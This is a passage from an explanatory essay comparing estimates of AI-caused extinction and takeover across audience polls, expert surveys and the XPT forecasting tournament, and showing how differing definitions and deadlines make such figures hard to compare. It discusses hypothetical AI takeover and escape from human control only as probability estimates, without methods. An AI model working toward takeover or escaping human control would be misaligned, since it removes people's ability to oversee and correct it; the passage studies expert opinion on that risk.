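| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and six went down. The median exaggerates the change because the middle person moved from one range into the next. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, gives a better idea of it. After an hour of argument, the audience was still not close to a common estimate. At the end of the evening, 35% put the risk below 40%, including at least 27 people who agreed with the warning.

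People who had heard less about the subject before the talk raised their estimates more after it. Of the 15 who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it, and the average rise was three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but two people are far too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing. It's more telling that how much people had heard before made no clear difference to their estimates at the start, and that the less experienced people gave noticeably higher figures only after the talk.

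Social pressure could explain part of the rise. After hearing a speaker argue that AI may kill everyone, people who see the same questions again may feel that they know which answers the speaker would like. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, though anyone can weigh the published figures without relying on his interpretation.

The high starting figures are weak evidence about people in general, since the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares compare their 93% with two other groups who saw the same sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a survey by their student association. The March 2026 audience was on the same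 campus but included only four undergraduates, and half of its members worked outside academia. AI had also advanced a lot since the earlier polls.

The 40% also shows that agreement with the Statement is not automatic, even though agreeing commits a person to so little. Self-selection is less of a problem for the comparison between words and numbers than for the averages. The attendees' answers fell on both sides of 40%, even though people who choose to attend such a talk might be expected to think alike about the risk. A less self-selected audience would probably have varied at least as much.

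### Leaders of work on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, for people who lead efforts to reduce existential risk. In a survey from February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

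The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. More people chose a figure in the twenties than in any other ten-point band, but a second cluster answered 50% or more, including nine respondents who gave at least 70%. In odds, the highest answer was 361 times the lowest. The top of the middle half was about six times the bottom, also in odds, so the disagreement doesn't come only from a few unusual people.

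These answers fit the pattern of the signatories' public estimates, with one large group well below even odds and another well above. That lends some support to the public estimates, since respondents at the summit could answer anonymously. But nobody at the summit gave a figure below 5%, while Aaronson and MacAskill both did in 2023.

The organisers asked where people who work on existential risk should direct more or less effort. This question was more specific than the Statement, which they did not ask respondents to endorse. The clearest result was that 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort to go towards the danger that a group of people would use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents largely agreed on this priority even though their credences ran from 5% to 95%. They were more divided on AI systems that escape human control. Opinion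 leaned very slightly towards less effort on that danger overall, but respondents who expected AI able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

People who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in expected dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in the estimates (the square of the correlation).

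Critics raised several objections to the sample when the results appeared. The sharpest was that the survey repeated one group's views back to it. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same group, and then reported what "leaders and key thinkers" believed. The critic who made this objection guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted that the event drew on people concerned with existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, because many respondents would already have had settled views and many had probably answered before they read much.

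One critic pointed to several widely read memos that urged more work on the danger of people seizing power with AI. If the memos had any influence, they would have affected the answers about effort more than the probabilities. A second critic thought the meeting was too large for everyone there to count as a leader, and proposed judging its range of opinion by whether the strongest opponents of the prevailing view were invited. This critic didn't know the guest list but expected a middling result. A third observed that people who think powerful AI is far off seldom become leaders in AI safety, and that researchers who focus on AI's present harms would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

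Each of these objections makes the median a less reliable measure of expert opinion, but none accounts for the spread. If the organisers invited people who think alike, the range among everyone who worries about AI is probably wider than 5% to 95%, and the people left out would mostly have given low estimates.

The question is another reason for caution, because it covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent thought outright extinction would be fairly hard to cause and was mainly thinking of the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Respondents also defined disempowerment differently. One would not count a future in which humans like us were gone but human values still shaped events.

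### AI researchers in 2023

The largest survey of people who build AI systems dates from the autumn of 2023, when the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who led the survey, had signed the Statement a few months earlier. AI has changed so much in the three years since that the survey is now more a historical record than a picture of current opinion.

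Grace and her colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares report in a comparison with their own audience. When the question specified the next 100 years, the median was again 5% and the mean 14.4%.

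The mean answer was 16.2%, about three times the median of 5%, which points to a large disagreement. At least half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, so the lower half averaged at most 5%, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. Many newspapers reported the survey with lines such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction", which makes it sound as though the researchers had agreed on a figure.

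They agreed more closely on a recommendation. About 70% of those who answered a question on research priorities said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. Different researchers received different questions, so one can't match the answers person by person, as one can in the Harvard poll. But if both results hold for the field as a whole, at least a fifth of researchers must have wanted more safety research while putting the risk at 5% or less. A call for more research is also easier to accept than the Statement, because a person could support it out of concern about fraud or unreliable software without considering extinction.

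An earlier round of the survey, in 2022, had similar results with fewer people. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that 48% of the 738 respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents were thus almost evenly divided over whether the risk reached 10%. Hinton now compares a risk of that size to a car so likely to roll over that nobody would get in.

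The medians of the three surveys are 5% for the researchers, 25% for the leaders and about 50% for the Harvard audience before the talk. These figures can't establish whether people worry less the more they know about building AI. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody would restrain the AI companies, while the leaders could allow for the chance of restraint. The researchers answered more than two years before either of the other groups. Kestin and Soares add that career choice could bias researchers towards low estimates, since someone who thought AI very likely to destroy humanity might have picked a different job. Separating the effect of expertise from the effects of wording and date would require asking different kinds of people the same questions at the same time.

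## The forecasting tournament that put experts and superforecasters side by side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters the same questions over four months in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The organisers also paid participants who disagreed to try to change each other's minds.

Two of the organisers, the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters, had applied for the funding in the summer of 2021. Many people were then citing *The Precipice*, a recent book in which the philosopher Toby Ord included a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls looking for something more systematic. He found single figures in policy reports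 and a set of numbers that people at a conference had written down in a hurry.

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote a summary of the AI results with the Institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but her summary also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. AI had the most questions, so the organisers recruited more experts on AI than on, say, climate change.

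There were 59 questions. Everyone had to estimate the main existential risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions. The participants then went through four stages:

1. Each person gave forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
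2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, describes this as a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted forecasts again.
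4. Each merged team saw the forecasts of the other teams and could revise a last time.

At every stage people also had to explain their numbers, and by the end they had written more than five million words.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people once the outcome is known, but most of the participants in this one won't be alive in 2100, and no one can be paid if humanity is extinct by then. Three months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes too slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

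For questions with an early answer, the organisers could still pay for accuracy. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by reporting the probability they really believe. A simple rule of this kind charges a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a person who believes *q* and reports *p*, the expected penalty is

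q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters have an incentive to report what they believe. That incentive is very weak for very unlikely events, however. Someone who believes 30% and reports 40% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. Someone who believes 0.1% and reports 0.001%, a hundred times too low, adds about 0.000001.

For the years after 2030, the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants first gave their own estimate, which earned no reward. They then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, and earned more the closer they came. Since they couldn't see those estimates, a good way to predict what careful, well-informed people would conclude was to think the question through carefully. The method depends on whose answers participants have to predict. Karger pointed out that someone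 predicting the answer of a random passer-by in New York would probably say 50%.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the method on questions whose answers soon became known. They randomly assigned members of the public to three groups of about 500. People who had to predict superforecasters' answers were as accurate as people who were paid for being right, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method works for short-run questions, on which superforecasters are known to be accurate, but much weaker evidence that it works for questions about 2100, because nobody knows whether superforecasters' answers are a good target that far ahead.

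The third reward was for persuasion. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

### The gap between the groups

The AI questions covered two events, catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of all humans within five years, or over 800 million people today. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) observed that it's unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed people over decades. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Neither definition includes a world in which billions survive but have permanently lost control to AI.

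| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and 200 for extinction by 2030. In percentage points, however, the gap was widest for 2100 and almost zero for 2030, because both groups thought extinction by 2030 was extremely unlikely.

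Waiting until 2100 will barely help to decide between the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Both groups expect humanity to survive, with a probability of 97% by the experts' median and 99.62% by the superforecasters'. If it does, Bayes' rule would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 1.03.

Nuclear war offers a second comparison between specialists and superforecasters:

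| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| From nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| From natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | almost none | 0.9 |
| From any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it said that, in percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But the ratios between their extinction estimates were similar for both risks. Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as superforecasters did, and AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times as high. Whatever separated the two groups on extinction was therefore not specific to AI.

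The experts' greater worry didn't extend to asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes, on which the two groups gave practically the same answer. Karger thinks they agreed because there are millions of years of data on roughly how often such events happen, whereas the dangers they disagreed about have no such record. He sees the agreement on natural causes as evidence against the idea that experts are just worse at handling small probabilities.

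The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten suggested this was because people on remote islands and in bunkers would probably outlive a nuclear war, but an AI could hunt the survivors down. According to Hadshar, participants who thought extinction by AI unlikely argued that killing millions of people in very remote places would be a huge logistical task, and that an AI would have little incentive to do it. Others answered that an AI might have many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

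### The spread inside each group

The individual answers, which the Institute published, are spread too widely to form two camps around the medians of 3% and 0.38%. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even leaving out people who answered zero. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, the lowest must have been one in 100 billion or less. That is at least four million times lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate for extinction by natural causes.

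That answer was extreme, but at least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk below about one in five million. On an ordinary chart, their answers look the same as an answer of 0.1%, because about half of the superforecasters' answers form a single clump just above zero.

The superforecasters' median doesn't show how widely their estimates varied. If the forty least worried had each divided their estimate by a million, the median would still have been 0.38%. The organisers' charts also left out some of the highest answers, because they stopped just above the 95th percentile. In the first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 21.9%, about 200,000 times the group's final median for that date.

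AI experts were closer together on 2100, but they still disagreed widely. Of the 29, all but two gave estimates spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The other two were lower by orders of magnitude, so at least two AI experts were less worried than the median superforecaster. Knowing only that someone was an AI expert, a reader could have guessed that their estimate was probably above 0.38%, but not whether it was 1% or 90%. For 2030, the AI experts' estimates covered about ten orders of magnitude.

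The 15 general existential risk experts agreed with one another most, and their answers for 2100 still differed by one or two orders of magnitude. Like the leaders at the Summit on Existential Security, they were a self-selected group. The superforecasters' answers on nuclear extinction clustered around one in a thousand, except for one person who said one in a trillion.

Some participants answered exactly zero. A median can include zeros as the lowest answers, but a logarithmic chart, on which each step is a factor of ten, can't show zero. One workaround is to plot the zeros at one in a quadrillion. Calculations of the average spread in orders of magnitude have to leave them out, which makes the group look more united than it was. It's also unclear whether these participants thought extinction by AI was impossible or had rounded a tiny number down.

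The same doubt applies to many of the tiny answers. Karger said there is very little research on whether people can forecast accurately at such low probabilities, and that such research is hard to do. If researchers ask about one-in-a-billion events, almost certainly none will happen, and the person who said 1% will look about as good as the person who said one in a million. Members of the public also gave far lower estimates when the Institute changed the format of the question. So the factor of 100 billion shouldn't be taken literally. But rounding can't explain why some superforecasters thought the danger was close to zero and others put it at several percent or more.

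Some of the expert medians are also fragile because they come from so few people. The tournament had only 14 nuclear experts, so their median is the midpoint between the seventh and eighth answers. A median of 0.55% could, for example, come from one expert who said 0.1% and another who said 1%. In that case, one expert changing their answer could have moved the median to 0.1% or 1%.

The Institute later ran a study of nuclear risk with the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear war. Its experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and a different set of superforecasters gave 1%, so the experts were again several times as worried. The superforecasters' figure is surprising because it is lower than the 1.83% by 2050 that the XPT's superforecasters, who had similar records, gave for a larger and therefore less likely disaster. A catastrophe meant more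 than 10 million deaths in this study, compared with 800 million in the XPT.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats as well. Some critics took this as a sign that the forecasts reflected temperament, meaning general optimism or pessimism. Karger conceded that this was possible but offered two other explanations. Participants may disagree about how well the world copes with shocks of any kind, which is a factual question. Or they may expect AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely, in which case a belief about AI would raise all three estimates.

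### Good predictors of other people's answers

Participants who did better on reciprocal scoring, which measured how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure (16 people), the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts.

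The evidence for giving the lower estimates more weight is thin. Doing so would make sense if people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting events. But the top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Many people also assume that others think as they do. Anyone who does this and happens to have a low estimate will predict the superforecasters well, and so earn a good score without any special insight into AI.

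### Four months of argument

Participants in the tournament persuaded each other very little. Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The gap between the two groups' estimates halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points. The experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times, which Karger regarded as hardly any change. Both groups lowered their estimates, and the gap shrank only because the experts lowered theirs by more. By the usual statistical test, the narrowing was unlikely to be chance, but that test treats the forecasts as independent of each other, which is doubtful for people who had argued in the same teams for months. Karger wasn't sure that arguing had changed the experts' estimates at all, since they might have been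 responding to news about AI safety at the time.

A modest amount of evidence would have closed the remaining gap. To go from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have needed only three independent observations, each twice as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that is not. The typical superforecaster did not find three arguments that strong in the tournament's five million words, and the typical AI expert found none there that lowered their estimate to 0.38%.

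Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, as Bayes' rule requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

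The first of these findings is weak support, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2060 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is stronger support, because these people had months to find out what the others thought. But both findings are about the most worried participants, and the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

Karger followed the discussions as they happened and saw arguments of very mixed quality. In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence, and they got no further. In other exchanges, someone pointed out an overlooked fact and the other person revised a forecast. Karger also blamed the format, because nobody had to speak to an opponent face to face and no moderator asked two people exactly where they disagreed.

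Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had similar complaints. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. This participant also spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and never felt any connection with a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". Another had often wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complicated discussions. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, since experts and superforecasters spent the second stage in separate teams before meeting each other.

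Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the real obstacle was a difference in background. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. He had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that, as Astral Codex Ten quotes him, he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed. His main success was with a skeptic who believed AI could not understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the skeptic came to think the problem might be solvable. But the skeptic probably had other doubts that the two never got to discuss.

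### Who the experts were

The most serious objection to the comparison is that the experts were not a representative sample of any group. The organisers wrote to laboratories, universities and think tanks, asked their contacts to spread the word, and received about 500 applications. Two analysts judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, younger on average than most people's idea of an expert.

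The expert group also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long paid special attention to extinction risks. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap on AI could therefore reflect differences between people inside and outside the movement. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

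Karger replies that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier expert surveys. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which chose people by their publications, supports him on AI. Its median of 5% covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, but it is much closer to the XPT experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The nuclear results also suggest that effective altruism doesn't fully explain the experts' estimates. Ord, whose estimates are well known in the movement, put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, while the XPT's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone at more than five times that.

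Selection may have affected both groups. Karger suspects some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. He also knows of three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions wouldn't be enjoyable. If these people were typical of those who declined, a complete sample would have shown an even wider gap between the groups.

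### How hard people tried

Critics also doubted that the participants had engaged properly. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Some of the conversations reminded Karger of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". McCluskey felt that 59 questions divided everyone's attention too much and would have preferred a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

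Karger accepts much of this. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. He agrees that the drop-outs make it hard to say how much opinion moved, since people who left early had less chance to change their minds. He believes they wouldn't have moved much anyway, but that can only be a guess. The initial forecasts avoid this problem because people gave them before anyone had dropped out. Those forecasts show a wider gap than the final ones.

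He also says that critics can always claim people would have agreed if they had tried harder. That is less plausible here because even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, and a smaller project in 2023, in which people spent far longer on AI alone, ended with the two sides still far apart.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, a well-read person could still regard recent progress in AI as mostly hype. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

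There were early attempts to estimate how much the date mattered. The Institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their numbers. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023. Astral Codex Ten applied the same proportional rise to the superforecasters, which would raise their estimate from about 2% to 5%. That is still less than half the AI experts' 2022 estimate.

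A survey after the tournament better indicates how much faster progress might change the two groups' forecasts. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, and defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation of society. The superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance. Among the 78 who answered, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they supposed it had happened. Among the 20 or so AI experts who replied, the median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI, compared with about nine times before. However, people don't always react to an event as they expected to, and the few forecasters who were asked again in 2023 had seen only the beginning of the progress made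 since the tournament.

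## When different numbers are about different events

The XPT's organisers spent six months on definitions so that everyone would forecast the same events by the same dates. People who state a P(doom) in an interview or a post usually define much less, so two of them may give different numbers without disagreeing.

Two people's disagreement is merely verbal if they would give the same probability once someone specified the event, and substantive if they would still give different ones. Two people can also agree falsely, by giving the same figure while expecting different things. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what each person counts as doom and by when it must happen. It also matters whether they assume that someone builds very advanced AI, what they assume people do about the danger, and whether the figure is their own judgment or one adjusted for the views of others.

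Three signatories of the Statement on AI Risk gave figures of about 20% in 2023, each for a different event. Bengio's was for a catastrophic outcome with no date specified, and Christiano's was for the death of most humans within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. She could die in a disaster that most people survive, so her 20% can't be used as an estimate of human extinction.

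### What counts as doom

Christiano published a whole set of probabilities because people kept asking him for "the" chance of a really bad outcome, and his answer depended on which version of the question they meant. On a podcast he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, and had also said that the chance of doom might be 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used only the 50%. His written figures were more detailed:

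| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| of which: systems that humans built | 15% |
| of which: smarter systems that those systems built later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of a takeover | 11% |
| of which: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

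The 46% is the sum of 22% for a takeover, 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. When people hear "doom", they probably most often picture takeover and mass death, but Christiano thinks these overlap only partly. He gives a 31% chance that at least one happens and an 11% chance that a takeover kills most people within the ten years.

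One reader had put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90% and believed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. After seeing the breakdown, the reader realized that they disagreed less than it had seemed. If we take the reader's figure as 85%, its odds are about 23 times the odds at 20%, but only about 7 times the odds at Christiano's actual 46%. Most of the apparent gap came from using the same words for different events, though a smaller, substantive disagreement remained.

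Another reader put the chance of takeover at 24%, almost the same as Christiano's estimate, but the chance of doom at only 31%. The world seemed to this reader very robust to dangers other than takeover, and it would take active effort to derail it. If each had given only a figure for doom, one would have seemed more pessimistic in general, when they differed mainly about what else could go wrong.

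Technical terms don't remove the ambiguity. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and they include mass unemployment as a possible example. The XPT also set its threshold for a catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, but those people had to die within five years. Someone could consistently give 50% for the first definition and 1% for the second. Grey and Segerie's definition of existential risk includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Humans could run such a regime using AI as a tool, so it needn't involve an AI takeover or human extinction.

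In a comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024), a reader invented a conversation in which two people miss their real disagreement because they use these different meanings. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob thinks she means extinction, asks why AI would kill everyone, and gives his own P(doom) as 5%. Alice leaves believing that Bob expects humanity to stay in charge, but Bob thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Their forecasts for loss of control are nearly the same, but they disagree about whether it is acceptable.

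### From takeover to extinction

It's sometimes possible to convert one person's figure into an estimate for another event. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that a takeover, if it happened, would lead to human extinction with a probability of about 25%. Multiplying the two gives

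0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or roughly 9%

The 9% combines two people's figures, so it isn't strictly anyone's credence. The combination is reasonable because Shlegeris said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's analysis of what would follow a takeover, though his own figure might differ. The two figures also cover different periods. Greenblatt counted any extinction that a takeover caused within 300 years, excluding cases in which humans freely chose to die out or become something very different. The 9% is therefore the chance that AI takes over within ten years and that extinction follows within about three centuries. The chance that a takeover causes extinction within the ten years must be lower. However, the calculation leaves out any extinction that AI might cause without taking over.

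Even this rough conversion changes how Shlegeris compares with Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Shlegeris's converted estimate for extinction is slightly lower than Hubinger's, and it would be lower still if it were also limited to a decade. Comparing his original 35% with Hubinger's figure makes him look about three times as worried.

Greenblatt also expected a takeover to kill about half of the people alive, on average. Multiplying that by Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives 17.5% of humanity, or 1.4 billion expected deaths. Only about half of those deaths come from the 9% chance of extinction, and the rest come from takeovers that leave survivors. Someone who compared two people's extinction estimates alone could miss a large difference in the number of deaths they expect.

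The same conversion gives a rough test of whether Aaronson's 2% and Hendrycks's 80% differ only because they are about different events. If Hendrycks meant takeover and would accept Greenblatt's estimate that one takeover in four leads to extinction, his estimate for extinction would be 20%, still ten times Aaronson's. The gap would close entirely only if Hendrycks thought that one takeover in 40 leads to extinction. Aaronson was also counting only extinctions in which the generative AI race played a central part, which could explain some of the remaining factor of ten, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

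Vitalik Buterin's P(doom) is about 12%, and he told *Doom Debates* that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A viewer put doom at 60% and extinction by 2050 at 10%. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, but their odds of doom, the broader event, differ by a factor of 11. The viewer thought Buterin was overconfident that doom, if it came, would come so soon and kill everyone. By Buterin's figures, the probability of that given doom is at least 75%. Christiano's figures give less than 43% for a similar question.

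### Deadlines and conditions

Changing the date can change a forecast more than changing the forecaster. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the AI experts' median was 150 times as high. Both factors are far larger than the ratio between the two groups' medians for 2100. Some people who give no date intend none. Lex Fridman's 10% is apparently the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI and signed the Statement, gave 50% "given an undefined time period".

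No standard formula converts a risk estimate for one date into an estimate for another. If Hubinger's 10% per decade stayed constant until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%. If most of the danger came in the few years after very powerful AI arrived, and those years fell within the next decade, the total for the century would be little more than 10%. Comparing his estimate with other people's estimates for 2100 requires knowing which of these he has in mind.

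Many figures also assume that someone has already built the dangerous technology. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for the British government, gave 50% in October 2026 on the condition that superintelligence is created. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 asked researchers to assume that AI able to outdo human workers would exist at some point. The XPT's main questions made no such assumption. To get an unconditional figure, one has to multiply:

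chance of catastrophe = chance that advanced AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose one person thinks advanced AI is 90% likely to arrive this century and 10% likely to be catastrophic if it does, while another thinks it is 10% likely to arrive and 90% likely to be catastrophic if it does. Leaving out catastrophes from weaker AI, both put the total risk at 9%, even though they disagree about each probability behind it. If such AI arrived, the first person would put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the second would put it at 90%.

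Assumptions about prevention are harder to specify. Christiano's 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that humans built assumes realistic efforts to prevent one. He thought the probability would be about 50% with no effort at all, and that eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if that continued indefinitely. He wasn't sure what "no effort" would mean, since companies would do some of the work just to make a good product.

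A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) raised the same problem with a comparison to asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so a forecast of impact that allows for those efforts would be lower than one that doesn't. The lower forecast wouldn't mean the efforts were unnecessary. Forecasters can leave human action out of an asteroid forecast, but leaving it out of an AI forecast removes the risk as well, because there would be no AI. A question can still specify which laws pass or whether the companies carry on unimpeded, as the Harvard poll did, so the reader went too far in concluding that this problem makes the probabilistic approach useless. But two people who both say they are assuming "no intervention" may be imagining different scenarios.

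In the discussion of Christiano's figures, a reader put the chance of disaster at over 95% if policy were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano compared this with his own 50% for no effort and thought the difference pointed to a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% was for worlds in which the measures people tried turned out to be insufficient, however large the danger really was. That condition almost guarantees a very high figure. The two percentages were therefore about different events, and it was the explanations that showed the two did still disagree. The reader was confident that making such AI safe would be much harder than building it, while Christiano had little sympathy for confidence in either direction.

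### A person's own judgment

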